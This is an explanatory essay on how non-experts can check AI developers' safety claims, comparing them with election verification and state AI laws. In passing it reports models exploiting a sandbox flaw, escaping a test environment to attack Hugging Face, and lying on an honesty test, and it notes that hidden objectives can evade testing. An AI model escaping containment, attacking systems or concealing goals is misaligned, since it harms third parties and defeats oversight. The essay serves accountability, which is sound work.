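# How people without technical expertise can check AI safety claims

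## What it means to check a safety claim without expertise

A safety claim is a developer's assertion that an AI system, or the way the company builds and runs it, keeps some risk acceptably low. Companies that build the most capable systems regularly make such claims when they release a model, along with test results and descriptions of its safeguards. These claims influence laws, purchasing decisions and news coverage, but the company holds most of the evidence and has reasons to overstate safety. *Don't Trust the Process*, a 2026 paper on AI accountability, points to a race in which responsible development takes time and money, while trade secrecy, privacy and security give developers grounds for withholding details from outsiders.

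A lay checker is someone without training in machine learning, such as a journalist, legislator, official or citizen, who wants to know whether a safety claim is true. Lay checkers usually encounter these claims in a system card or a safety framework. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and responding to each level of risk. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its framework, and that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly. Much of the evidence in both kinds of document comes from red-teaming, a practice AI developers adopted from computer security in which people try to make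 a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses.

### Four claims and what would refute them

Here are four typical safety claims, in simplified wording:

- The refusal claim: "The model refuses 94% of harmful requests."
- The outside-test claim: "Outside testers found no dangerous capability above our threshold."
- The framework claim: "We follow our published safety framework."
- The isolation claim: "Our internal tests are isolated and monitored."

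To refute the refusal claim, someone would have to put the same requests to the same version of the model and count noticeably fewer refusals. They would need the list of requests, the exact version and the rule for what counts as a refusal, including whether half an answer with a warning counts. Outsiders often have none of this information, which the company holds. Any customer can test the model with a harmful request, but one harmful answer wouldn't refute the claim, which already allows for six failures in a hundred. Twenty failures in a hundred would be worth reporting if the customer's requests resembled the company's.

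The claim about outside testing contains two statements. The first is about what the testers concluded, and a journalist can check it by asking them, provided the company has named them and they are free to talk. The second is that the model lacks the capability, which one successful demonstration would refute but no number of failed attempts can prove. For hidden properties, such as an objective the model conceals, this is because a model that hides the property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*.

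The framework claim is the easiest for a layperson to refute, at least in part. If the framework promises a report before each release and none appears, anyone can see that the company broke its promise. Other steps, such as running a test or having a committee approve a launch, happen inside the company, and only employees can see whether they took place. The wording also matters, because a promise to take "appropriate measures" is too vague for any event to break.

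The isolation claim would be false if a model got out of its test environment, or if nobody was reading the logs. Staff could see that, and perhaps so could the owner of any computer the model reached, but everyone else depends on disclosure. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that during external testing a partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to read files outside it. The public knows about the incident because Anthropic chose to publish it, and Anthropic itself rated the severity as low.

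### What counts as a check

Checking a claim means gathering evidence that could have counted against it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls claims verifiable if they are falsifiable and if people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely they are to be true. This definition doesn't require certainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), also led by Miles Brundage, is stricter and defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Checks by non-experts rarely meet that stricter standard. They usually make a claim more or less believable, and occasionally refute one.

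Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" to mean making information about a developer's operations or systems available, but a company can disclose a great deal without giving anyone the means to catch it in an error. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how this happens with rules on disclosing training data. What the rules require often doesn't match their stated goal, authorities don't enforce them, and the disclosures do little to change companies' practices or improve public understanding.

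A clear explanation is not a check either. The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but as Seth and Sankarapu point out, it sets no standard for how faithful the interpretation must be. Under a permissive reading, a developer could meet the requirement with a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the input that seem to have mattered most. The overseer could easily understand the map but would have no good reason to believe that it shows how the system reached its output.

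Finally, trust is a state of mind that a check may or may not justify. Brundage and colleagues use the verb "trust" to mean gaining confidence in another party's claims based on evidence. They compare this to air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions that support airline safety, not because of the manufacturer's publicity. Hardly any passenger has inspected those institutions either, so a second distinction matters.

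In a direct check, the lay checker sees and understands the evidence firsthand, for example by noticing that a promised report is missing. In a delegated check, someone else does the checking and the lay checker judges only whether to believe them, as when accepting a government institute's finding about a model's hacking skills. There is nothing wrong with delegating, and it works well for airline passengers, but the lay checker is then asking who made the claim, what they saw and who paid them, rather than whether the claim is true. Many real checks combine the two. A reader may be able to confirm directly that an outside tester published a report, but still have to trust the tester about what it says.

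### Whether the test matches the claim

The 94% figure in the refusal claim is legible, meaning that a lay checker can understand it without help, but it may still measure the wrong thing. A test is valid if it measures what the claim is about. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a test score. On this definition, validity depends on the claim being made, so a test that is good evidence for a narrow claim can be poor evidence for a broad one.

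Checking a safety claim means asking three questions that take no technical training to ask: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which even experts with doctorates score about 65%. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer questions of that type. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialized science in general, because the test covers only three sciences and has no open-ended questions. It gives little support to a claim of general graduate-level reasoning, which would need evidence from other kinds of reasoning and from outside science. They call these ratings of support subjective. Their guide concentrates on what models can do, but they say the method extends to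 claims about risk.

The same approach applies easily to the refusal claim. Suppose the 94% comes from a list of blunt requests, each typed once. The company claims that the model refuses harmful requests, but it tested only those requests in that form. Two of the guide's more detailed questions then apply: does the test cover all the relevant cases, and does the result hold in other settings? The list may contain no requests disguised as fiction or schoolwork, and a person who wants a harmful answer may keep pressing over twenty messages. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 is more precise than the simplified claim. It describes "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests", meaning requests made in one message. Leaving out "single-turn" would make the claim broader than the test, and the report deals with longer conversations separately.

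Seth and Sankarapu call a claim fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may well be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is.

### Scores and verdicts

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences, distinguishes descriptive claims from normative ones. A descriptive claim reports a result, such as "The model refuses 94% of harmful requests," while a normative claim makes a judgment about that result, such as "The model is safe enough to release." Under the paper's rule, a claim is normative if whoever makes it uses it to argue that a developer may deploy a system, that the system has or hasn't crossed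 a threshold, or that the safeguards are adequate. So the 94% figure is descriptive in a table of results but becomes normative once the company gives it as a reason for release.

They sort safety claims into five types and list, for each, what an outsider would need in order to evaluate it.

| Type of claim | Example | What an outsider needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a named test | Prompts, model version, scoring rules, instructions for the judge | The prompts, the instructions to raters, the reason for the pass mark |
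| Effect of safety training | Training cut toxic output by 80% | The untrained model, training settings, the test software | Nearly all of the training and test machinery |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons of mass destruction above a threshold | The test procedure, its scope, the threshold and the reason for it | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get around its safeguards | The attempts, the scoring rules, the model version | The attempts and the scoring rules |
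| Overall risk verdict | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, scoring criteria, qualifications of the raters | A clear method and any independent access |

The refusal claim and the outside-test claim both resemble examples in the table. Unlike the example it resembles, the refusal claim does not name its test, so a checker cannot begin to find out what the company tested.

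In most of machine learning, researchers must disclose more when a result matters more. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that safety claims reverse this pattern, which they call the evidential inversion. Anyone can download the code, model and fixed test set behind a standard image-recognition result, even though its consequences are modest. For safety tests, which matter more, developers typically publish only a summary figure. They describe red-team findings on weapons without giving the procedure, and they publish almost nothing that an outsider could trace to support the overall verdict on a model, which influences governments most. The main example Vishwarupe and colleagues give is the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside institutes published evaluations, but key parts of the risk report were redacted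 and no third party could reproduce the safety findings. They say this was the most cooperative disclosure they could find.

Vishwarupe and colleagues based the ranking on their own judgment, informed by published transparency scores, rather than on a count of claims. Part of the pattern also has an innocent explanation. Questions that test whether a model can help build a biological weapon are dangerous to publish, so even an honest company will disclose less when the stakes are higher. The researchers accept this, and say that confidential reviewers should see the material and that the company should claim less where even this is impossible. That seems right, but it means people without expertise have to rely on those reviewers to check the claims that matter most.

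On normative questions, though, lack of expertise is less of a handicap than it looks. Whether a model refuses 94% of the requests on a list is a technical question, but engineers have no special authority to decide whether six failures in a hundred are acceptable or who should bear the risk. A legislator who cannot evaluate the test behind the claim about outside testing can still ask who set the threshold and what would happen if a model scored just below it.

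### Journalists, legislators and citizens

Time is the most basic constraint. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, part of a series on the forum LessWrong covering each such card, says its writer skipped parts of the card. A citizen with an evening will read the summary. A journalist may have days, and can call people who have read the rest. Specialists sometimes publish guides to the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how verifiable the reporting is without trying to evaluate the models.

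Citizens, journalists and legislators also differ in what evidence they can get. Citizens have the product and the public documents. Journalists also have sources inside companies, but they cannot compel anyone to hand over anything. Legislators can in principle, but not all of them have that power in practice. After a series of AI security incidents in the summer of 2026, Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of August 24, and separately asked the Speaker for hearings with company chiefs under oath. The Democrats were in the minority, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. They could ask about matters like the isolation claim, but OpenAI could decide how much to answer.

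People without such power can sometimes use the law instead. New US state laws require AI companies to publish frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, warns that if these documents are inconsistent with what a company tells investors and customers, the company may be liable under both the AI statutes and securities, fraud or consumer-protection law. A patient reader can find such inconsistencies when both documents are public.

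### How much is checkable today

Brundage and colleagues were dissatisfied with ethics principles. By 2020 more than 80 AI organizations had published some, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organizations followed them. The report, by 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes, grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco and recommended ten mechanisms for producing evidence. The institutional mechanisms are outside audits, red-team exercises, rewards for people who report flaws, and the sharing of incidents. The software mechanisms are records of how a developer built and used a system, research into what goes on inside models, and techniques that protect the privacy of data. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for computing so that academics can test companies'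 claims.

Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, which announced that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. For a lay checker, most of the mechanisms improve delegated checks, since only a specialist can read an audit trail or inspect a chip. The authors acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all. They also complained that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with the information available.

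Six years later that complaint still holds. For *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether an outsider could validate each one using only the information released with it. Using a six-field rubric, Chaudhury judged 21% of the claims, or about 13, directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what the evaluation required. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. The rubric is custom-made, the claims concern performance and reliability as well as safety, and the sample is so small that even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. "Verifiable" here also means verifiable by someone who knows how to run an evaluation, so the share a layperson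 could check directly is probably lower.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, at the same conference, graded a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. Overall, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported, 28.1% unsubstantiated and nearly half partially supported. The uncertainty range Mahule reports, 33.5% to 42.8%, fits the overall well-supported figure. The figure for safety claims alone must be less certain because it rests on fewer cases. The below-average support for safety claims agrees with the evidential inversion, and here the evidence is a count. But the claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone from a large company to a hobbyist can share a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that tests other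 people's models. They are only indirect evidence about the system cards of the leading companies, which have far more staff to document a claim and more reason to withhold the details.

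## Elections: a procedure every citizen must be able to check

Outsiders can check only a minority of AI safety claims, and usually only if they know how to run an evaluation. German constitutional law sets a stricter standard for elections. The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Research on voting machines has since shown what meeting such a standard requires, and that few people check even when they can.

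### The German judgment

The case began when two citizens challenged the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Roughly two million people in five states had voted on electronic machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed keys, a display confirmed the choice, and the machine stored the vote only in an electronic memory module. When the polls closed, the machine added up the votes and could print the totals. The national measurement institute had tested sample machines and the interior ministry had approved them, but the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

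The court reasoned that an election transfers power from the people to parliament, and that the legitimacy of everything the state does afterwards depends on that transfer. Officials have a duty to run elections properly, but the court held that this duty alone cannot provide that legitimacy. Voters' trust must be well-founded, so people must be able to detect manipulation and refute unjustified suspicion.

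The court reasoned that elections in a republic are the joint concern of all citizens, so monitoring them is also a task for citizens, and each citizen must be able to understand and verify the central steps without technical training. It also reasoned that the rule of law requires that citizens can see what state bodies do, including those that run elections. The court therefore set a general rule that the public must be able to examine every essential step of an election unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception.

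Computers make the rule harder to satisfy. Falsifying a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery. Nobody can watch a voting machine's calculation, and one software error or manipulation can affect every machine that runs the software. The court therefore required that voters be able to verify that the machine has recorded their vote correctly, at least as the basis for a later recount. The Nedap machines failed this test because people in the polling station could confirm that the machine had processed as many votes as there had been voters, but not that it had recorded them correctly. Reading out the memory again would only have produced the same figures.

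The government had argued that expert testing, official approval, secure storage and local organization together gave very strong protection. The court refused to accept this delegated check in place of a direct one, because experts and officials, however competent, cannot do the checking on the citizen's behalf. It didn't find that anyone had done this work badly, and it left open whether the machines met the technical rules. Testing and approval happen long before election day, and only specialists can evaluate them. The court thought publishing test reports and source code would add little, for the same reasons. The complainants also raised a problem with the checksum each machine could display, a string of characters meant to confirm that nobody had altered its software. The same software calculated the checksum, so a manipulated program could have displayed the expected one.

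The rule has exceptions. Postal voting is allowed even though nobody can watch the voter fill in the ballot, because it lets more people take part, and universal participation is itself a constitutional principle. Voters also mark their ballots in secret, but secrecy doesn't prevent them from checking how a machine recorded their choice. The court held that using machines to avoid accidental mistakes or get faster results did not justify giving up all verification. The constitution doesn't require a quick result, and German officials usually have a provisional one within hours anyway. The court found the machines unconstitutional because citizens could not check them, but it let the 2005 result stand because nothing suggested that a machine had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with one.

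The interior ministry objected that the principle would be "overstretched" if everyone had to be able to verify an election down to its technical details. When the Bundestag rejected the original complaints, it had argued that with modern technology people may presume a system works if it has passed a special examination. Airline passengers make the same presumption about planes. A strict standard could also rule out useful technology, since voting machines can prevent invalid ballots and help people who have difficulty marking paper.

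The judgment is less restrictive than the objection implies. It covers only essential steps, and it allows machines that print a record for the voter to check and scanners that count marked ballots. The court excluded computers that keep the only record of the votes in their own memory. It left open whether other technical methods might qualify, and cryptographic ones are an obvious candidate. The objection is stronger where nobody can produce a record that laypeople understand, as with much of what AI companies claim. The court's reasons also depend on the special role of elections in a democracy, so they don't show that every important technology must meet the same standard.

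### How paper makes a computer's count checkable

When voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them, the ballots remain as a record that the scanner's software cannot alter. People can count them by hand in front of witnesses and compare the result with the scanner's count. Specialists call such a system software-independent, which means that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome.

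Counting every ballot by hand is slow, and a random sample is usually enough. In a risk-limiting audit, people examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, and if that evidence doesn't appear, they count all the ballots. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when the reported outcome is wrong. With a limit of 10%, an audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

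1. Officials list how many ballots each batch contains. If three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, then ballot number 254 is the 24th in the second batch.
2. People at the audit generate a random starting number in public, for example by rolling dice. A published program turns it into a list of ballot numbers, and anyone who knows the starting number can reproduce the list.
3. Officials fetch those ballots, and the auditors read the votes by eye.
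4. The auditors apply a fixed rule that tells them whether to stop, draw more ballots or count everything.

In the simplest version, called a ballot-polling audit, the auditors decide when to stop by keeping a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the winner got 60% of the valid votes in the scanners' count. The auditors allow for a small error and use 59%. Each sampled vote for the winner multiplies the score by 1.18 (twice 0.59), and each vote for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82 (twice 0.41). These factors compare how likely such a vote would be if the winner had 59% with how likely it would be in a tie. Once the score passes 9.9, the sample is about ten times as likely with a 59% share as with a tie, and the audit stops. If the score falls below 0.011, the auditors count every ballot by hand. Fourteen votes for the winner in a row would end the audit, but votes for other candidates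 lower the score, so an audit of a 60% result takes about 120 ballots on average.

A comparison audit needs fewer ballots, but the auditors must know how the machine read each ballot so that they can check those readings against their own. If they find no discrepancies, the number of ballots they need is 4.8 divided by the margin, where the margin is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots cast. The table gives sample sizes for a two-candidate race at a 10% risk limit, assuming that every ballot contains a valid vote and the scanners made no mistakes.

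| Winner's share | Margin | Ballot-polling audit (average) | Comparison audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 ballots | 24 ballots |
| 55% | 10% | 480 ballots | 48 ballots |
| 52% | 4% | 3,860 ballots | 120 ballots |

A comparison audit needs 480 ballots when the margin is 1%, and more if it finds discrepancies. When the margin is 10%, each ballot on which the machine gave the winner a vote meant for a loser adds 70 ballots to the required sample.

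The number of ballots auditors need to check hardly depends on the size of the electorate. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and checking an average of 3,860 of them, or about 0.03%, would have been enough to confirm a win with 52% of the vote. Auditors checked a much smaller election, the 2011 mayoral race in Merced, California, which had a margin of about 2.7%. The county's system couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so a doctoral student's software read images of all 7,120, and the auditors posted its readings online before drawing the sample. The four people present each contributed two digits to the starting number for the random draw. The auditors then examined 198 ballots, and all of them matched the software's readings.

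An observer can directly check the dice rolls, the ballots and the multiplication, which needs only a pencil. Most observers would have to take the statistics behind the stopping rule on trust, although the fallback, a full hand count, needs no statistics. According to Verified Voting (2022), an American nonprofit, risk-limiting audits check who won a contest and are not meant to check individual machines or districts. They also assume that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since election day. Without convincing evidence of that, Lindeman and Stark warn, an audit "might be mere theater".

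### Being able to check and actually checking

An audit also relies on the paper showing what voters chose, which is less certain when a computer fills in the ballot. On a ballot-marking device, the voter chooses candidates on a touchscreen and the device prints a completed ballot, which the voter carries to a scanner. Only the voter can notice if faulty or malicious software prints a different name, because every later count and audit will reproduce the error.

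In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested how often voters notice when a machine prints a ballot that doesn't match their choices. In 2019 they set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines bought on eBay and reprogrammed to alter one of the voter's choices on each printed ballot. The 241 participants, who believed they were trying out a new type of machine, each voted on 13 contests from a recent election. Some got no encouragement to check their printed ballots, while others got one of several prompts.

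| What participants got | Number | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing: the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the "official record" statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
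| A list of candidates to vote for, and the "reviewed" question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Without prompts, only six of the 91 participants reported the error, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. The sign and the check-in reminder did not help, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed it. Speaking to voters after the ballot had printed worked somewhat better. The largest improvement came from combining a spoken prompt with a written list that voters could compare with the printout. However, those groups were very small, and the researchers had chosen the candidates on the list, whereas real voters would have to bring their own lists.

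Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, tested whether voters miss errors because they can't find them or because they don't look. In their similar experiment with 108 people in Houston, only 25 examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 found at least one change. Instructions raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%.

In a follow-up study, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) gave 64 people a list of candidates to vote for and told them their job was to find any differences on the printed ballot. Participants made four errors across 1,440 contests, an accuracy of 99.8%. That figure includes unaltered contests that they correctly left alone. The design implies that about 224 contests had changes, and participants missed three of them, so they caught nearly 99% of the changes. On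 average, they spent 57 seconds on ballots with five contests and 226 seconds on ballots with forty.

Ordinary people can catch almost every error on a printed ballot when they expect errors, have a list to compare it with and take their time. Persuading voters to look may not be enough. In the Ann Arbor group told that the paper was the official record, 92% looked at their printout but only 16% reported the error. The observers counted anything over two seconds as looking, and a glance is a poor check of 13 contests. During a real election in Tennessee in 2018, half the voters didn't look at their printed ballots at all, and the rest spent an average of four seconds on at least 18 choices.

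### What a complaint proves

Suppose that 10,000 people vote on these devices and malicious software alters 100 of their ballots. If 6.6% of the affected voters report the error, officials will receive about seven complaints. If those seven voters get corrected ballots, 93 altered ones remain. Each moves a vote from one candidate to a rival, which changes the margin by two votes. Together they change it by 186 votes, or nearly 1.9% of the ballots, which would be enough to reverse a close election.

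The chance that none of the 100 affected voters complains is only about 0.1%, but seven complaints from 10,000 voters look much like the ordinary confusion of an election day. Bernhard and colleagues calculated that if the margin is m and voters catch and correct a share d of the altered ballots, an attack just large enough to change the winner would lead a share m × d / (2 × (1 − d)) of all voters to complain. With a margin of 0.5% and their detection rate of 6.6%, fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain. For complaints to exceed 1% of voters in such a race, people would have to catch and correct more than 80% of the altered ballots.

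Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that more complaints would not solve the problem. A voter who finds the wrong name on the printout cannot prove that the machine put it there, because the ballot is secret and nobody else saw which name the voter touched. The voter may have pressed the wrong button, and several of the Ann Arbor participants who spotted the change thought that they might have made a mistake. A voter may also be lying. If officials annulled an election whenever one voter in 400 complained, a small group could overturn any result it disliked. Officials could examine the machine instead, which might reveal tampering but could never prove its absence. Even if they were sure that the machines had altered votes, they could not find out who had won.

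Appel and colleagues want voting systems to be "contestable" and "defensible". A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes the outcome, it can produce public evidence of the change. It is defensible if, when the outcome is right, officials can show this publicly and answer false accusations. In their view, hand-marked paper ballots, stored securely and properly audited, are the only practical system that meets both requirements. They would reserve ballot-marking devices for people who cannot mark a ballot with a pen.

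Kortum and colleagues are more optimistic about the devices. They recommend that officials test them during voting hours by entering choices from a script. Everyone can know what the script contains, so a mismatch would be evidence against the machine. This addresses the problem of proof, but Appel and colleagues reply that catching a small, targeted attack would take too many tests to be practical, and that the only remedy after a failed test would be a new election.

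Estonia has gone furthest with voting over the internet. In the local elections of October 2025, Estonians cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, according to the official election site, Valimised.ee (2025). Internet voters can use a phone app to check that their vote has reached the server and is for the candidate they chose. In 2013, when the app was introduced, voters verified 3.43% of online votes, according to slides published by the Council of Europe. The organizers had expected 2%. By the 2024 European election the share had risen to nearly 10%, the highest until then, according to *I-voting* (2025), a page from RIA, the Estonian authority that runs the servers.

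Even these low rates make large-scale tampering risky. If a tenth of voters check, and an attacker alters 100 votes before they reach the server without being able to predict who will check, voters would catch about ten of the changes on average. But the app shows voters only which vote the server received, not whether officials counted it. Estonians also disagree about how much voters should have to take on trust. In a dispute over phone voting that reached the Supreme Court of Estonia (2025), one argument against allowing it was that voters can't independently verify an app from an app store.

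### Which AI safety claims have anything similar

Laypeople can check a paper election because it leaves a physical record, the rule for reading the record is simple, and rival parties have a reason to watch. When polls close in the United States, for example, poll workers and accredited challengers typically sign the totals that each scanner prints, and the public can inspect those totals.

Of the four typical safety claims, the framework claim comes closest to being checkable by every citizen, at least for public steps such as releasing a promised report. A published framework is a fixed record once someone has saved a copy, the rule is simple, and competitors, journalists and campaigners all have reasons to check. Anyone who notices that a report is missing can also show everyone else, which a voter with the wrong printout cannot do.

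The refusal claim could come fairly close to meeting this standard. A layperson can usually see whether an answer refuses a request, much as an observer can see which name a voter marked, so a company could let outsiders draw transcripts at random and count the refusals. Now the company produces and keeps the transcripts, and outsiders rarely see them. A customer who reports a harmful answer, like the voter at the ballot-marking device, can't prove what happened unless other people can get the same answer.

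The outside-test claim may leave a public record if the testers publish a report, but reading it takes expertise, and the company usually decides who gets access to the model. The isolation claim is most like the Nedap machines, because the logs are on the company's computers, the company tells the public what is in them, and no rival watches.

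## Comparing what a company promised with what it published

A reader without technical expertise can test the framework claim just by comparing a specific, dated promise with what the company later published, looking for omissions and contradictions. This can show whether the company kept its promise, but keeping it is evidence of safety only if the promise was a good one.

### What makes a promise checkable

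Readers can check a promise if it names an act, a date and a place of publication. A promise that applies only in some circumstances also needs a clear trigger. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule with a very clear trigger. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. About a week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the violation from the company's own documents.

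Gallagher compares this case with two from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article is from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and wants stricter rules.

| Company | Promise | What it then did | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
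| Google | New risk tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance" | Released a Deep Think update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro | Tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update; later, that it had run additional tests |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misaligned behavior for models with "High" cyber capability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, rated "High", and acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard | The rule covered only models that can also work alone for long periods |

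xAI and OpenAI replied that the promise did not cover the model in question, while Google said that its tests of the earlier model covered the update. With xAI, the numbers settle everything except whether coding models were exempt. Google's wording leaves far more room, since nobody can say how large an increase is "material". OpenAI itself called its own wording "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported, and according to Gallagher the company has no robust way to measure whether a model can work alone for long periods.

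Google could have made its promise checkable by writing, for example, "If an update scores ten or more points above its predecessor on any test we publicize, we will repeat our risk tests on it and publish the results in its model card on the day of release." The ten-point threshold is arbitrary, but the Deep Think update gained 53 points, so the rule would clearly have applied. A reader could then have checked whether Google kept its promise just by looking for the model card.

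A drawback of clear numbers is that companies can aim for them. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Readers cannot tell from the documents whether xAI had made the model more honest or only better at the test.

### What California and New York require

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same words, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and both states impose this duty only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York will start enforcing its law in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois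 has passed a similar law that also requires outside audits.

The amended bill text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives large developers these duties:

- They must publish a framework that describes in detail how they handle ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and the use of outside assessors.
- If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
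- By the day they release a new model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework, with the results. They may put it in the system card.
- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

California also requires a public report on each new model that includes risk-assessment results, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Because these laws specify what a company must do, when and where, a citizen can check whether it has complied. But the company still decides what its framework promises. The laws also cover only catastrophic risks, which New York defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

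Citizens who spot a violation can do little about it themselves. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the state's act gives private citizens no right to sue. Citizens also cannot see the serious incident reports that developers must send to a New York state office within 72 hours, because those reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims.

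### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For every category except manipulation, OpenAI defined three tiers of increasing capability.

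On September 14 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, after comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company later published about its models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had assigned no tier in any category to the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, to GPT-5.6 itself in July, or to GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards did not mention the tiers. Anyone can repeat this comparison by opening the framework, noting the four categories, and searching each system card for the word "tier". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that the law lets the company decide what its rules say, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

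OpenAI replied that it was "confident" that it had complied. It said that an older document, its Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer one explained how its practices fit legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older framework, and Astra's "Critical" cyber rating comes from that assessment. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. That omission stood out because in July OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face, an incident at the center of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI responded to the incident in August by asking the state to strengthen SB 53.

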